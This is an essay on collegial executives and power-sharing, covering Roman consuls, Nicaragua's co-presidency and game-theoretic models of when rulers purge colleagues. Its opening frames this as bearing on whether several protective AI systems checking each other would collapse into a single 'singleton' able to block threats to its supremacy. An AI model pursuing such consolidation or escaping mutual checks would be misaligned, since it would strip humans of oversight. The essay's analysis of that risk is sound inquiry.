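# Collegial Executives and Power-Sharing in History, and When They Collapse into Single Rule

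## What shared supreme authority is and how it can end

A collegial executive is a supreme executive of several members, none of whom can command the others. Two consuls headed the Roman Republic, and either could obstruct the other. Switzerland has had a governing council of seven since 1848. Revolutionaries, generals and peacemakers have all set up such bodies, mostly because they feared what one person would do with all the power and hoped that each member would keep watch on the rest. Power stayed divided for centuries in Rome, but in other cases one member held all of it within a few years.

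People who think about advanced AI have begun to ask the same question. They imagine a protective AI, a highly capable system built to guard humanity against catastrophe. A lone system would be a single point of failure, because nothing comparable could stop it if its goals turned out wrong or somebody captured it. Some therefore propose several systems that check each other. A critic may reply that several would become one, much as the economist Gordon Tullock claimed that juntas shrink to one man. The result would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. That reply rests partly on a historical claim that can be checked.

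### What counts as a collegial executive

*Political Executive*, an older encyclopedia entry, places governments on a continuum from one-man rule to genuine collegiality, and says that the officials who make up an executive usually number twenty or thirty at most. A cabinet under a prime minister can fall almost anywhere on this continuum. Where a disciplined party holds the majority, the prime minister is about as safe from the legislature as a president is, and the ministers are subordinates. The coalition cabinets of Scandinavia come much closer to real joint decision, by the same account. The boundary is not sharp, but a usable test is whether one member can give the others orders or dismiss them. If so, the executive has a single head, regardless of its size.

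The separation of powers gives different tasks to different bodies, so that a legislature makes law, courts judge and an executive governs. A collegial executive splits a single task, governing, among several people. The United States separates powers about as thoroughly as any country, yet its executive has one head. A country can do both, and this matters because a separate body may then act as an outside arbiter, which is a body that is not part of the executive and can appoint, remove or overrule its members. Without an outside arbiter, only the members themselves can check one another. A senate, a parliament or an electorate can be the arbiter. The Swiss parliament, for instance, elects all seven federal councillors every four years.

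Power-sharing between communities has a different purpose, which is to prevent any one ethnic or religious group from ruling alone. Political scientists use the term consociational democracy for a system in which the leaders of distinct communities govern jointly, with vetoes, proportional shares and autonomy for each. Such a system may have a collegial executive, as Bosnia and Herzegovina does, but it does not need one. Lebanon instead reserves the offices of president, prime minister and speaker of parliament for three different communities.

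Collegial executives themselves come in a few main forms.

- Two equal heads: Rome's consuls, whom the citizens elected for a year at a time.
- A council: Switzerland's Federal Council, whose presidency rotates and carries no authority over the other members.
- A junta, meaning a small committee of military commanders that rules a state: the chiefs of Argentina's army, navy and air force after the coup of 1976.
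- A communal presidency: that of Bosnia and Herzegovina, with one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb member.

### Four endings, of which one is consolidation

A shared executive may persist, as the Swiss council has. One member may take power from the others, as Octavian did after sharing control of Rome with Mark Antony and Lepidus. The arrangement may also break up through deadlock or war and leave nobody in control of the whole. Yugoslavia's collective presidency, which led the country in practice from 1980, collapsed with the federation in 1991. Finally, a lawful authority may replace the shared executive. Pennsylvania had a Supreme Executive Council of twelve from 1777 until 1790, when a new constitution gave the state a single governor, and Uruguay replaced its governing council with a president in 1967.

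Shared supreme authority ends in consolidation only when one member takes over the shared power, whether by law, by force or gradually. Other endings are easy to mistake for consolidation. Pennsylvania and Uruguay both ended up with a single chief executive, but no councillor had absorbed the power of the others. Voters chose the new governor and the new president, who answered to a legislature and faced a limited term. Yugoslavia fits the definition even less, because its breakup left the territory with more rulers than before.

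The words "by law" in the definition make some cases hard to classify. A member who gets a frightened assembly to vote him his colleagues' powers has consolidated power, even if every step was legal. This differs from lawful replacement in who ends up with the power and whether anyone outside the executive was free to refuse. Coups by outsiders are also hard to classify. When a general who never sat on a council throws out all its members and rules alone, the result is single rule, but not because one member outmanoeuvred the others, so it is a different kind of failure for someone who wants to know whether mutual checks hold.

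Whether shared rule counts as lasting depends on when one looks. An observer in 100 BC would have had good reason to think the consulship would last.

### Nicaragua's two presidents

An executive can also be shared under the constitution while one person holds power in practice. Nicaragua is the clearest current example. Since February 2025 it has been, on paper, a diarchy, a state with two equal rulers. Under the reform law, available in the legal database Leybook, the presidency consists of a "Co-Presidente" and a "Co-Presidenta", whom voters elect by relative majority for six years. The presidency commands the army, the police and the interior ministry, and "coordinates" the legislature, the courts and the electoral authority. If one co-president dies or resigns, the other serves out the term.

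These articles give nearly every power to "the Presidency" but contain no rule for a disagreement between the two co-presidents. They give neither co-president a veto over the other, name nobody to break a tie and assign no separate fields of work. They list only death and resignation as permanent vacancies, so an incapacitated co-president would keep the post. An office designed for two co-presidents to check each other would have needed rules for most of these matters.

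The drafters evidently had another purpose. Daniel Ortega, who has governed since 2007, proposed the reform, and it made his wife and vice-president, Rosario Murillo, co-president. Matteo Paolanti and Francesco Saccoliti, in Verfassungsblog's *From Democracy to Dynastic Rule* (2025), point out that voters had never elected Murillo to that position, and they read the clause as tailored to the couple. International IDEA's *Nicaragua* (2025), however, records that the National Assembly presented the double office, with one man and one woman, as a guarantee of women's equal participation in politics. Whatever the motive, Ortega created his own colleague, which is an unusual way to set up two rulers to restrain each other.

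Ortega had sat on a plural executive before, the five-member junta that governed after the Sandinista revolution of 1979. The other members were Sergio Ramírez, Violeta Barrios, Alfonso Robelo and Moisés Hassan, according to Iglesias's *Entre rumores sobre su salud, Ortega se acerca a dos décadas* (2026). Ortega coordinated the junta until 1985 and then became president. Barrios, better known by her married name of Chamorro, defeated him in the 1990 election. The authorities have branded at least 452 opponents and critics, including Ramírez, as traitors and stripped them of their nationality, according to 14ymedio's *Nicaragua reforma su Constitución para blindar el poder de Ortega y Murillo* (2026).

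Ortega, who shares Nicaragua's presidency with Murillo, turned 81 in November 2026. Two days earlier he had appeared in public for the first time in 68 days, and Iglesias describes him as visibly diminished, with relatives close by in case he fell. El Espectador's *Murillo ya prepara la sucesión de Ortega en Nicaragua* (2026) reports that Murillo is already preparing the succession. The opposition newspaper La Prensa had gone further a year earlier in *Rosario Murillo Tightens Her Grip* (2025), calling her the "absolute center of power" and Ortega "little more than a puppet". Confidencial, a news outlet that works from exile, likewise describes the regime's inner circles as subordinate to her alone.

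These accounts call for a little caution, because both outlets are hostile to the government and outsiders cannot watch the couple make decisions. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Nicaragua* (2026) still describes a government of Ortega and Murillo together. But appointments and dismissals are easier to observe, and they point the same way as the outlets' accounts. The political scientist José Antonio Peraza told Confidencial that Murillo was replacing people loyal to Ortega with people loyal to her, sometimes by putting two officials in the same post. Bayardo Arce, Ortega's economic adviser and a veteran of the revolution, is among those who have fallen. He has been in prison since July 2025 and was convicted of money laundering in January 2026.

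No outside arbiter remains either. *Daniel Ortega establishes Latin America's last dictatorship in Nicaragua* (Maldonado, 2026) describes how Ortega has brought the courts, the electoral council and the National Assembly under his control over nearly two decades. In July 2026 he announced an end to elections. The amendment that the Assembly passed in September, in the first of two votes, however, keeps elections but bars "traitors to the homeland" from taking part and lengthens terms from six years to seven. Nicaraguans were originally due to vote in November 2026. The 2025 reform moved the date to 2027, and the new amendment, which the Assembly plans to ratify on 18 January 2027, would move it to November 2028. *Nicaragua's Dictatorship Deepens*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a longer term suits Murillo because it makes her less likely to have to face an election with only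 her own name on the ballot.

If Ortega still makes the final decisions, the co-presidency is one man's regime with an heir already in office. If La Prensa is right, power has gradually passed from Ortega to Murillo, which is consolidation even though both titles remain in use. The evidence leans towards the second reading but does not settle the question. The double office does not work as a check under either reading. Ortega's death would make Murillo sole president for the rest of the term without a vote, and any resistance she might then meet would come from outside the presidency. BTI (2026), a regular assessment of political systems, identifies the central question as whether key factions in the Sandinista Front and the military will support the succession.

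*Political Executive* gives a rule for such cases: "We must look at the substance and not the form." The number of people who hold the top office is weak evidence of shared power. Better evidence is whether a member has ever blocked a colleague and stayed in office, and whom the soldiers obey.

### Which cases to study, and what any list leaves out

Besides Nicaragua, eight cases or groups of cases are worth studying closely: the Roman consuls; the triumvirates and the Tetrarchy, in which three or four commanders divided the Roman world; the French Directory; the Swiss Federal Council; Uruguay's two governing councils; the collective leaderships of the Soviet Union and China; the juntas of Argentina, Chile and Sudan; and the governments that rival communities share in divided countries. Each has a reasonably full record of what the members did to one another. The cases differ in size, in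 how the members got their seats and in whether an outside arbiter stood over them, and together they cover all four endings. They are not a random sample, because nobody keeps a complete register of shared executives from which to draw one.

Any list of shared executives that a historian compiles from memory will include too many collapses, because a collapse has a date, a victor and usually a biography of the victor. Augustus and Stalin are famous partly because they got rid of their colleagues, while few people outside Switzerland could name a single member of its Federal Council. As an invented example, suppose that 100 states have had shared executives, that 30 of these ended in consolidation, and that historians write at length about 27 of those 30 but only 14 of the other 70. Their readers would conclude that about two thirds of shared executives fall to one member, when the true figure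 is 30 per cent. The famous cases are therefore poor evidence of how often takeovers happen, though they are good evidence of how they happen.

Many of the less famous plural executives began in revolution or war and were short-lived, including Milan's Ambrosian Republic (1447 to 1450), England's Commonwealth (1649 to 1653), the Parthenopaean Republic in Naples (part of 1799), and the Directorate of Ukraine (1918 to 1920). New governments in such conditions often fall whatever their form. We can't blame the number of rulers without knowing how single rulers fared in equally bad circumstances.

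The choice of what to count as one case also matters. A table may list Switzerland once, but its 26 cantons and its municipalities also govern themselves through councils. Counting each canton would make shared executives look far more durable, but it would be somewhat misleading, since the cantons are subject to a federal state and do not hold supreme power.

At least one bias works in the opposite direction. If an officer seizes power with two partners and gets rid of them within a month, chroniclers will probably record the event as his coup, and lists of shared executives will omit the brief junta. Such lists therefore also miss fast consolidations, though no one knows how many.

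## A model of when rulers remove one another

In *Autocracy* (1987), Gordon Tullock argued that a junta tends to shrink until one man is left. Any member can hope to gain by plotting against the others. Either he takes sole power or his colleagues remove him, and the group gets smaller in both cases. As long as two members remain, one of them still has a reason to plot.

This reasoning treats each plot as separate from the next. A general whom a colleague invites to help remove a third will wonder what happens to him afterwards, and if he expects to be the next victim he'll refuse. Whether enough members refuse depends on how strong each of them is. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, worked out when they would. The three economists published a revised version in 2008 and took up Tullock's claim directly a year later in *Do Juntas Lead to Personal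 Rule?*

### The rules of the model

Each member of the ruling group has a fixed amount of power, which can be pictured as a number of loyal regiments. Any subgroup with more than half of the group's total power can remove everyone else. Those removed lose their regiments and have no further say. The survivors may then remove some of their own members in the same way. When the removals stop, those who remain divide the spoils of office in proportion to their power. Each member therefore wants above all to survive, and then to have partners who are as weak as possible.

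No member can make a binding promise. Two plotters may swear to be loyal to each other once the third is gone, but no court will enforce this promise. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) traces this commitment problem to the lack of institutions, above all independent high courts, that make promises credible in democracies.

A self-enforcing coalition is a ruling group in which no subgroup is both able and willing to remove the other members. Formally, let γ(X) be the total power of a group X. Then:

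- A group of one is self-enforcing.
- A larger group X is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller group Y for which γ(Y) > ½ γ(X) and Y is itself self-enforcing.

The second rule uses "self-enforcing" in its own definition. This isn't circular, because Y is always smaller than X, so one can start with groups of one and work upwards. Requiring Y to be self-enforcing accounts for willingness, since people join a plot only if they would be safe in the group it leaves behind.

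If the whole group is self-enforcing, no one is removed. If not, a self-enforcing subgroup with a majority of the power takes over. If several subgroups could do so, the one with the least total power prevails, because its members get the largest shares.

### Four small groups

With two members of unequal power, the stronger has more than half and removes the weaker.

With three members of powers 3, 4 and 5, the total is 12, so a removal needs more than 6. No member has that much alone, but any two do together. If the two weaker members removed the strongest, the member with power 4 would then remove the member with power 3. The weakest member can foresee this, so he refuses to join the plot. The other two possible plots fail for the same reason, since the weaker plotter would always be removed next. All three stay in office because no two of them can trust each other.

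If a fourth member with power 10 joins, the total is 22 and a removal needs more than 11, so he can't take over alone. He can't find partners either, because any two of the others have at most 9 between them, and in a group of three he could remove them both at will. The members with 3, 4 and 5 have 12 together and already know they are safe with one another, so they remove him. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin interpret the fall of Lavrentii Beria after Stalin's death this way.

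If the fourth member has 7.5 instead of 10, he is no longer too strong for every partnership. A group of 4, 5 and 7.5 would be self-enforcing, because 7.5 is less than the other two members' combined 9. The other three still remove him, because a coalition of 3, 4 and 5 has less total power and so gives each of them a larger share of the spoils. The member with 5 gets 42 per cent in that group and would get only 30 per cent alongside 4 and 7.5.

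But if the strong man first disbands some of his regiments and goes down to 4.5, any three of the four would form a self-enforcing group with a majority. The least powerful such group is 3, 4 and 4.5. They remove the member with 5, and the man who disarmed gets 39 per cent of the spoils instead of nothing. Going down only to 6 would not save him, because he would still claim the largest share and the others would still remove him. The plan also works only if his colleagues can see that the regiments are gone and the member with 5 doesn't disarm first.

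### Numbers, deaths and newcomers

A self-enforcing group becomes unstable whenever it gains or loses a single member. If a newcomer is weaker than all the old members together, they have a majority of the enlarged group and can expel him without then having to fear one another, because their own group was self-enforcing. If he is stronger than all of them together, he can expel them. A death also makes the group unstable. If the survivors were a self-enforcing group, they could have removed the dead member while he was alive, and the original group would not have been self-enforcing.

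*The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) extends the series by one member. The group 3, 4, 5 is stable, 3, 4, 5, 10 is unstable, and 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 is stable again. The member with 20 has just under half of the total of 42. In any smaller group he would have more than half and could remove the others, so nobody will join him in a plot. The other four can't unite against him because the three weakest would then remove the member with 10. If the strongest member dies, the three weakest do remove the member with 10. In the model, a ruling group can therefore go for years without a purge and begin one as soon as its strongest member dies.

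When the members have nearly equal power, only their number matters, and the stable sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each twice the previous one plus one. A group of two is unstable because one member is always slightly stronger and can remove the other. A group of three is stable because any two who removed the third would be left as an unstable pair. Groups of four, five and six are unstable because three members can form a majority, remove the rest and then be safe together (in a group of six, the three must be the slightly stronger half). In a group of seven, three members are too few to remove the others, and a majority of four, five or six would itself break up afterwards, so no one attempts a removal.

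The pattern changes if power is exactly equal, as when each member has one vote and a tie changes nothing. Egorov and Sonin show that the stable sizes are then 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A council of three is unstable because two members can vote to remove the third, after which neither can outvote the other.

| Members | Nearly equal power | Exactly equal votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stable | stable |
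| 2 | unstable | stable |
| 3 | stable | unstable |
| 4 | unstable | stable |
| 5 or 6 | unstable | unstable |
| 7 | stable | unstable |
| 8 | unstable | stable |

The table's general lesson is that a group's safety depends on which smaller groups would be safe. It is a poor guide to how many seats a council should have, because a council of three is safe in one column and unsafe in the other, and the columns differ only in how a tie works out. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin predicted from the first column that three-person juntas or councils should be more common than two-person ones. That may well be true, but it would be weak support for the model, since many countries have an army, a navy and an air force, and a junta of their commanders would have three members anyway.

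A stricter rule for removals can make a stable group unstable. Suppose that removing members takes more than two thirds of the power instead of more than half. In the group 3, 4, 5, the two stronger members have 9 of the 12, which is enough to remove the weakest. Once they are alone, the member with 5 has 5 of the 9, which is enough to remove his partner under the old rule but not under the new one. So 4 and 5 can now trust each other, and they remove 3. A threshold of four fifths would protect all three again, because no pair could reach it.

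### Short-sighted members and members who keep their regiments

Tullock's conclusion follows if the members look only one step ahead. In almost any group of two or more, the members other than the weakest together hold a majority of the power; the only exception is an exactly equal pair. If a majority sees only that removing someone would increase its share, it will remove him, and the removals will continue until one man is left. In a group whose members have power 3, 4 and 5, the member with 3 would help to remove the member with 5 because his own share would rise from 25 to 43 per cent. He would not foresee that the member with 4 would then have enough power to remove him.

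Suppose the members also collect spoils between rounds. If 3 joins the plot, he gets 43 per cent once and then nothing, and if he refuses, he gets 25 per cent in every round. Refusing is better for him as long as he values each round at more than about 42 per cent of the one before it. That is easy to meet in quiet times, but it could be hard in a civil war, or for a man who is ill or expects his colleagues to arrest him anyway. Many juntas begin in conditions like these.

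The model also assumes that removal is final. Suppose instead that members who lose their seats keep their regiments, and that any later change still takes more than half of the original total. In the group 3, 4, 5, the two weaker members can then remove 5 without fear of being removed by each other. To remove 3 afterwards, 4 would need more than 6 units of power, and he has only 4. He could get them by bringing 5 back, but his own share of the spoils would then fall from 57 to 44 per cent. The pair therefore holds, whereas 4 could have removed 3 alone if 5 had lost his regiments for good. Exclusion becomes easier and single rule harder, since a member can rule alone only if he had more than half of the power from the start. This result depends on the fixed division of spoils. If the members could bargain over shares, 5 could offer one of the pair a better deal, and coalitions might form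 and dissolve indefinitely.

### Gains that colleagues cannot see

Everyone in this model knows exactly how strong everyone else is. *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik 2009) drops that assumption and begins with a dictator who already leads a ruling coalition. The dictator can use his position to take more power than his allies agreed to, and they can deter him only by threatening a coup. But they can't fully observe what he does, and a coup might fail, so it makes no sense for them to risk their lives over every suspicious appointment. A dictator who understands this can increase his power in small steps.

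An example with invented numbers shows how a leader's gains add up. Suppose honest sharing is worth 50 to the allies, and a leader who cheats leaves them 30. A successful coup would bring them 60 and a failed one nothing. At first a coup has a 70 per cent chance of success, so it is worth 42 on average. The allies leave an honest leader alone, because 50 is more than 42, and move against one they catch cheating, because 42 is more than 30. But each power grab they miss lowers their chance of success by five percentage points. After five grabs the chance is 45 per cent and a coup is worth only 27. The allies now do better to submit and keep 30, even if they can see everything the leader has done. If they have a one in four chance of catching each grab, he gets through all five about 24 per cent of the time.

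Svolik distinguishes two kinds of dictatorship. In a contested dictatorship, the leader's allies can still credibly threaten a coup. In an established dictatorship, the leader has become too powerful for them to do so. A regime moves from the first kind to the second through personalisation, the growth of one leader's power at the expense of the group that brought that leader to office. Some leaders fall to a coup before this process is complete. Svolik uses this to explain why some dictators last a few months and others last decades.

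Svolik's mechanism also exposes a weakness in the stable trio of 3, 4 and 5. Suppose that the member with 5 quietly recruits. Once he has more than 7, he outweighs the other two together and can rule alone. Until then they can stop him, but removing him would leave them as a pair, and 4 would then remove 3. Since 3 loses his place either way, he has no reason to help. His fear of being removed next, which normally keeps the trio stable, also keeps him from acting against a member who is plotting to rule alone. The members would need a lesser punishment, such as taking back the new regiments, which the model does not include.

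Even allies who agree that their ruler has cheated may fail to act. Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, model a revolt that succeeds only if enough allies join it. An ally who joins gets whatever the challenger has promised, but also suffers the ruler's punishment if the revolt fails. Each ally has a slightly different impression of what the challenger would pay. An ally should join only if the offer appears to exceed ρ(b + r), where ρ is the fraction of allies the revolt needs, b is what the ruler now pays for loyalty and r is the severity of the punishment. Suppose half of the allies must join and the punishment is 100. If the ruler pays an agreed share of 40, a challenger has to offer more than 70. If the ruler cheats and pays nothing, the challenger still has to offer more than 50, because allies risk punishment if the revolt fails.

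Boix and Svolik argue that in governing councils, politburos and parliaments, rulers and allies can see more of what the others are doing, because they meet regularly under rules that everyone knows, and any breach of those rules is a warning. This openness also helps the ruler, because allies who cannot see what he is doing may wrongly suspect him of cheating and revolt. But a council provides only information, so it restrains the ruler only as long as the allies could overthrow him. Boix and Svolik expect a ruler to abandon the council once the balance of power has shifted far enough in his favour.

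### How well the assumptions hold

The first model's least realistic assumption is that power is fixed. Egorov and Sonin's version lets the survivors inherit a fallen member's power, but in proportion to what they already have, so the ratios between them stay the same. Real victors don't always divide the troops in proportion. In the group 3, 4, 5, 10, suppose the member with 5 units reaches the strong man's barracks first and takes over more than 6 of his 10. He then has more than half of the total and can remove the other two. If the members with 3 and 4 foresee this, they refuse to join the plot, and the strong man survives. Otherwise, the plot ends in single rule. Jandoc and Juarez (2017) built a model in which winners accumulate power and losers may join later coalitions. Jandoc's dissertation, *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, found that when members' power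 depends on their share of the spoils, self-enforcement can fail unless one restricts the distribution of power or the coalitions that may form.

Growing power doesn't have to end in single rule. *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo 2023) studies a ruler and an opposition who both always know how likely the ruler is to win a fight. The ruler sometimes gets a chance to become stronger, up to a physical limit that depends on things like military technology and geography, so the opposition is tempted to fight early. If the physical limit is neither very high nor very low, the two sides can settle on a lower one. The ruler stays within it because the opposition would otherwise fight, so they don't need a court to enforce it.

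Unless the physical limit is fairly low, the same situation can also end in a fight in which the winner takes everything, because each side expects the worst of the other. Communication helps them avoid this, but in Luo's model it also makes it much harder for the ruler to commit to restraint. Unlike in Svolik's model, the weaker side can see the growth in time to respond, which is a large advantage. This suggests that secrecy causes much of the harm in Svolik's model, although the two models also differ in other ways.

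A partner who receives a ministry or a command in a power-sharing deal can also use it to attack the ruler. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, gives the example of Chad, where a 1979 agreement divided the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence portfolio among three warring parties. The defence minister used his troops against the government and had won by 1982. A ruler who foresees this may prefer to fight at once from a stronger position. Both sides therefore have a commitment problem. Yet the partner's troops also stop the ruler from going back on the deal, so there may be no amount of shared force that reassures both sides.

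Egorov and Sonin cite Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2015), who found that ruling coalitions in Africa are relatively large and represent ethnic groups roughly in proportion to their size. This is evidence against a simple rule that winners exclude everyone they can. It is weaker evidence that joint rule at the top can last, because most of those coalitions were cabinets under a president who could dismiss the ministers.

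None of these models includes an outside arbiter, and adding one would not automatically make a group safer, because an arbiter that enforces every bargain also enforces those between plotters. If a court could hold 3 and 4 to a promise of mutual loyalty, they could remove 5 and share the spoils in peace, which they would not dare do without it. To protect all three members, the arbiter has to defend their seats, either by forbidding removals or by reserving that power for itself, as the Swiss parliament does when it elects the Federal Council. Short terms also help, since a ruler who must leave office in a few months is less of a threat and has less to gain from a plot. In the model, a pair cannot last unless the two are exactly equal, yet Romans went on electing pairs of consuls for centuries. The consuls served for one year, beside a senate whose members sat for life.

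## The Roman Republic's two consuls

Every year the citizens of Rome elected two consuls to lead the armies, summon the assemblies and propose laws. According to the traditional dating, the Romans created the office in 509 BC, after expelling their last king. They were still electing two consuls in 49 BC, when the civil war that ended the Republic began.

### Two holders of the same power

Each consul held *imperium*, the power to lead armies and judge disputes that had once belonged to the kings. The historian Devereaux, in *Collections*, contrasts this with the Greek city-states, which usually split a king's powers among different officials. The Romans thought imperium could not be divided, so they gave all of it to each consul.

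Rome always had exactly two consuls. When one died in office, the Romans elected a replacement at once, and if neither consul was available, a temporary official called an interrex held the election. In the later Republic, consuls had to be at least 43 years old and were supposed to wait ten years before standing again. They were immune from prosecution until they left office. Livy, in *Ab urbe condita* (1912 translation), traced Roman liberty to the one-year limit on the consuls' term rather than to any weakening of the kings' power.

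Within the city of Rome, the consuls took monthly turns holding the *fasces*, bundles of rods that symbolised a consul's right to use force. Twelve attendants called lictors carried them in front of the consul whose turn it was. According to Webb's *Collegiality and Religious Authority in the Roman Republic* (2022), the consul who held the fasces could start public business, while his colleague generally needed his cooperation to do so. The colleague kept the right to block him. A consul's bill often came to a vote after the fasces had passed to his colleague, so a consul who obstructed his colleague one month risked the same treatment the next.

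For much of the Republic, the two consuls were rarely in the same place for long. *The republic and its highest office*, by Beck, Duplá and colleagues, reports that between the late fourth and the late second century BC almost all consuls left Rome to go to war within two or three months of taking office. Each normally had his own task and army of about 20,000 men, roughly half of them allies. Two men fighting separate wars had little to quarrel about, and each knew the other had an army of the same size.

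The consuls also had several outside arbiters whom they could not dismiss. Matsusaka (2025), in *The democratic institutions of the Roman Republic*, describes the Senate, about 300 former office-holders who sat for life, as the core of policymaking even though it had almost no formal powers. The Senate assigned the consuls their tasks, released the money, authorised the raising of troops and decided whether a consul kept his command after his year was over. Ten tribunes, also elected by the citizens every year, could veto a consul's acts within the city. In 138 BC the tribunes imprisoned both consuls for drafting soldiers too aggressively. The citizens' assemblies passed the laws and could overrule everyone else.

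### Blocking and cooperating

The two consuls could probably rule without always agreeing, though the short reference article *Consul* says they could not. Many descriptions of the consulship start from its mutual veto, but Devereaux points out that a consul had to exercise his veto in person, so one determined to stop something had to follow his colleague around day after day. Andrew Lintott, a historian of the Roman constitution, doubted that colleagues had a formal veto at all. Matsusaka reports Lintott's view that a consul could only cancel out a colleague's action with a contrary action of his own.

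Lintott thought the second consul was mainly insurance, because he could do the work if the first was ill, dead or away. Webb finds this more convincing than the usual explanation of checks and balances, and cites Jean-Louis Ferrary's finding that consuls often proposed laws together, especially at the Senate's request. Such laws carried both consuls' names.

Cooperation therefore seems to have been normal. The power to obstruct may still have been important, because a consul who expected his colleague to block a bill had a reason to negotiate or to drop it, and a bill that nobody proposed left no trace in the records.

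Roman writers also saw a danger in colleagues who agreed too readily. They told a story about two boards of ten men who governed in place of consuls and tribunes while they wrote down the laws. The members of the first board, in 451 BC, took turns with the fasces, kept the right to block one another and governed well. Those of the second, in 450 BC, agreed never to interfere with one another. Each went about with twelve lictors, so that 120 crowded the Forum, and at the end of their year the ten refused to leave office. Much of this may be legend, but it illustrates how a government can become a tyranny while ten men still share power.

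### How old the pair was

The Republic may not have begun with two consuls. Beck and colleagues regard the traditional stories about the first pair as historically weak. Some scholars suspect that a single magistrate headed the early Republic, because Livy and others mention a *praetor maximus*, or chief praetor. In some years of the fifth century BC, the Romans elected larger boards of military tribunes with consular power instead of consuls. Pina Polo (2025), in *Cursus Honorum*, calls the first centuries of the Republic a time of institutional experimentation. Historians also dispute how old the monthly alternation of the fasces was. Simpson argued that Caesar invented it in 59 BC and that later writers projected it back into the distant past, but Webb rejects this.

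Evidence that Rome regularly had two consuls becomes reliable only with the reforms of 367/6 BC, which settled a long conflict between the old noble families and the other citizens. A consul first led an army against Rome nearly 280 years later, in 88 BC. That period is much shorter than the traditional figure, but it includes more than 550 consulships, and none of those consuls made himself sole ruler.

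### Dictators and divided armies

Two equal commanders could be too slow or too divided in a crisis, so the Romans could appoint a dictator, who had no equal colleague and could give orders even to the consuls. A consul usually nominated the dictator and gave him a specific task, such as repelling an invader. The dictator had to step down when the task was done, or after six months at the latest. He had nearly unlimited power for his task but could not make laws on his own.

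Many dictators only held elections while both consuls were away. Webb reports recent criticism of the old theory that the Romans invented the office to correct the faults of collegiality. Whatever its origin, the dictatorship let them suspend shared command without abolishing it. They stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC.

In 217 BC, after the Carthaginian general Hannibal had destroyed a Roman army at Lake Trasimene, the Romans made Quintus Fabius Maximus dictator. Even in this emergency he did not hold sole command for long, because an assembly gave his deputy equal authority. The deputy soon led his half of the army into an ambush, and Fabius had to rescue him.

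The next year both consuls, Lucius Aemilius Paullus and Gaius Terentius Varro, jointly led eight legions and their allies. This was unusual, since one consul with two legions decided most Roman wars. When consuls shared an army, they commanded on alternate days.

The best-known account of what followed comes from Polybius, a Greek historian who lived in Rome in the following century, in *The Battle of Cannae, 216 BCE*. Paullus wanted to avoid the flat ground near Cannae because Hannibal had the better cavalry. Varro disagreed and advanced the next day, when it was his turn to command. The day after, Paullus still opposed fighting there but could no longer withdraw the army, so he made camp. A few days later, when Varro was in command again, he led out about 80,000 infantry and 6,000 cavalry against some 40,000 infantry and 10,000 cavalry. Hannibal's men surrounded them and killed about 70,000,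 including Paullus. If this is right, taking turns was worse than following either man's plan, because Paullus couldn't undo Varro's advance and Varro could still commit the whole army in a single morning.

But Polybius had a motive to blame Varro, because he was close to Paullus's grandson, Scipio Aemilianus. The History Herald's *Hannibal and the Punic Wars* argues that Paullus was in command that day, since the Romans thanked Varro on his return and later gave him further commands. By Polybius's own account, Paullus also stood on the right wing, the usual place of a Roman commander-in-chief. Neither point is conclusive. However, Polybius also reports that the Senate had decided on a battle before it sent the consuls out, so Varro wasn't acting simply on his own impulse.

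Armies under a single commander lost too, as at Lake Trasimene. A clear order of rank did not always help either. At Arausio in 105 BC, the proconsul Caepio refused to take orders from the consul Mallius, who legally outranked him but came from a less distinguished family, and the Romans suffered another catastrophe. Cannae is a good argument against letting two commanders who disagree take turns leading one army, but a much weaker one against the consulship, because consuls normally had an army each.

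### From Marius to Pompey

The one-year limit on the consulship weakened before the practice of having two consuls did. Gaius Marius, a successful general, was consul in 107 BC and then every year from 104 to 100, while Germanic and Celtic tribes threatened Italy. The voters chose him each time, always alongside a colleague. But a consul who can expect re-election has less reason to worry about prosecutors or his colleague's goodwill.

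In 88 BC an assembly took command of a war in Asia Minor away from the consul Lucius Cornelius Sulla and gave it to Marius. Sulla led his soldiers to Rome and seized the city, and his fellow consul, Quintus Pompeius Rufus, joined him. The consuls' power to veto each other was useless because both were on the same side, and the Senate and the assemblies had no army at hand to stop them.

The consuls of the following year did fight each other. Gnaeus Octavius drove his colleague, Lucius Cornelius Cinna, out of Rome, and the Senate declared that Cinna was no longer consul. Cinna won over an army in southern Italy and returned with Marius, and their men killed Octavius. Sulla came back from the east, won another civil war in 82 BC and revived the dictatorship, this time without the six-month limit. He had thousands of opponents killed before he resigned.

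After Sulla, consuls usually stayed in Rome for ten months or more of their year, so colleagues who disliked each other had far more time to obstruct each other. The consuls of 59 BC, Gaius Julius Caesar and Marcus Calpurnius Bibulus, were old enemies. When Bibulus tried to stop the vote on Caesar's land distribution bill, Caesar's supporters drove him from the Forum and broke his fasces. Bibulus complained to the Senate the next day, but according to the Roman biographer Suetonius, nobody dared to propose anything. For the rest of the year he stayed at home and announced bad omens, which by Roman custom should have halted public business. Caesar ignored him and kept passing laws, and people joked that the consuls that year were Julius and Caesar.

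Bibulus had tried the lawful means of obstruction, and tribunes had supported him. These methods worked only as long as other people respected them. Caesar had a pact with the powerful Pompey and Crassus, and could fill the Forum with men who did not respect them. An assembly then gave Caesar a five-year command that included part of Gaul, and he later had the command extended. While he held it, nobody could prosecute him for what he had done as consul.

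Disorder prevented the election of consuls for 52 BC, so the year began without any. Gangs fought in the streets, and a mob burned down the Senate house. The Senate then accepted a proposal from Bibulus, who had opposed Pompey in the past, to make Pompey consul without a colleague. Historians have suggested that the senators wanted to avoid naming Pompey dictator, or to keep Caesar from becoming the other consul. Pompey restored order, and for the last months of the year he took his father-in-law, Metellus Scipio, as his colleague. Throughout, he was also governor of Spain and commanded its legions through deputies.

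### Colleagues or armies

The mutual check clearly failed in 59 BC, and in 52 BC the Senate set it aside. But the civil war that began in 49 BC was between two proconsuls, Caesar and Pompey, rather than between the consuls. Proconsuls were commanders who held a consul's military power without being consuls. The two consuls of that year fled Rome with Pompey.

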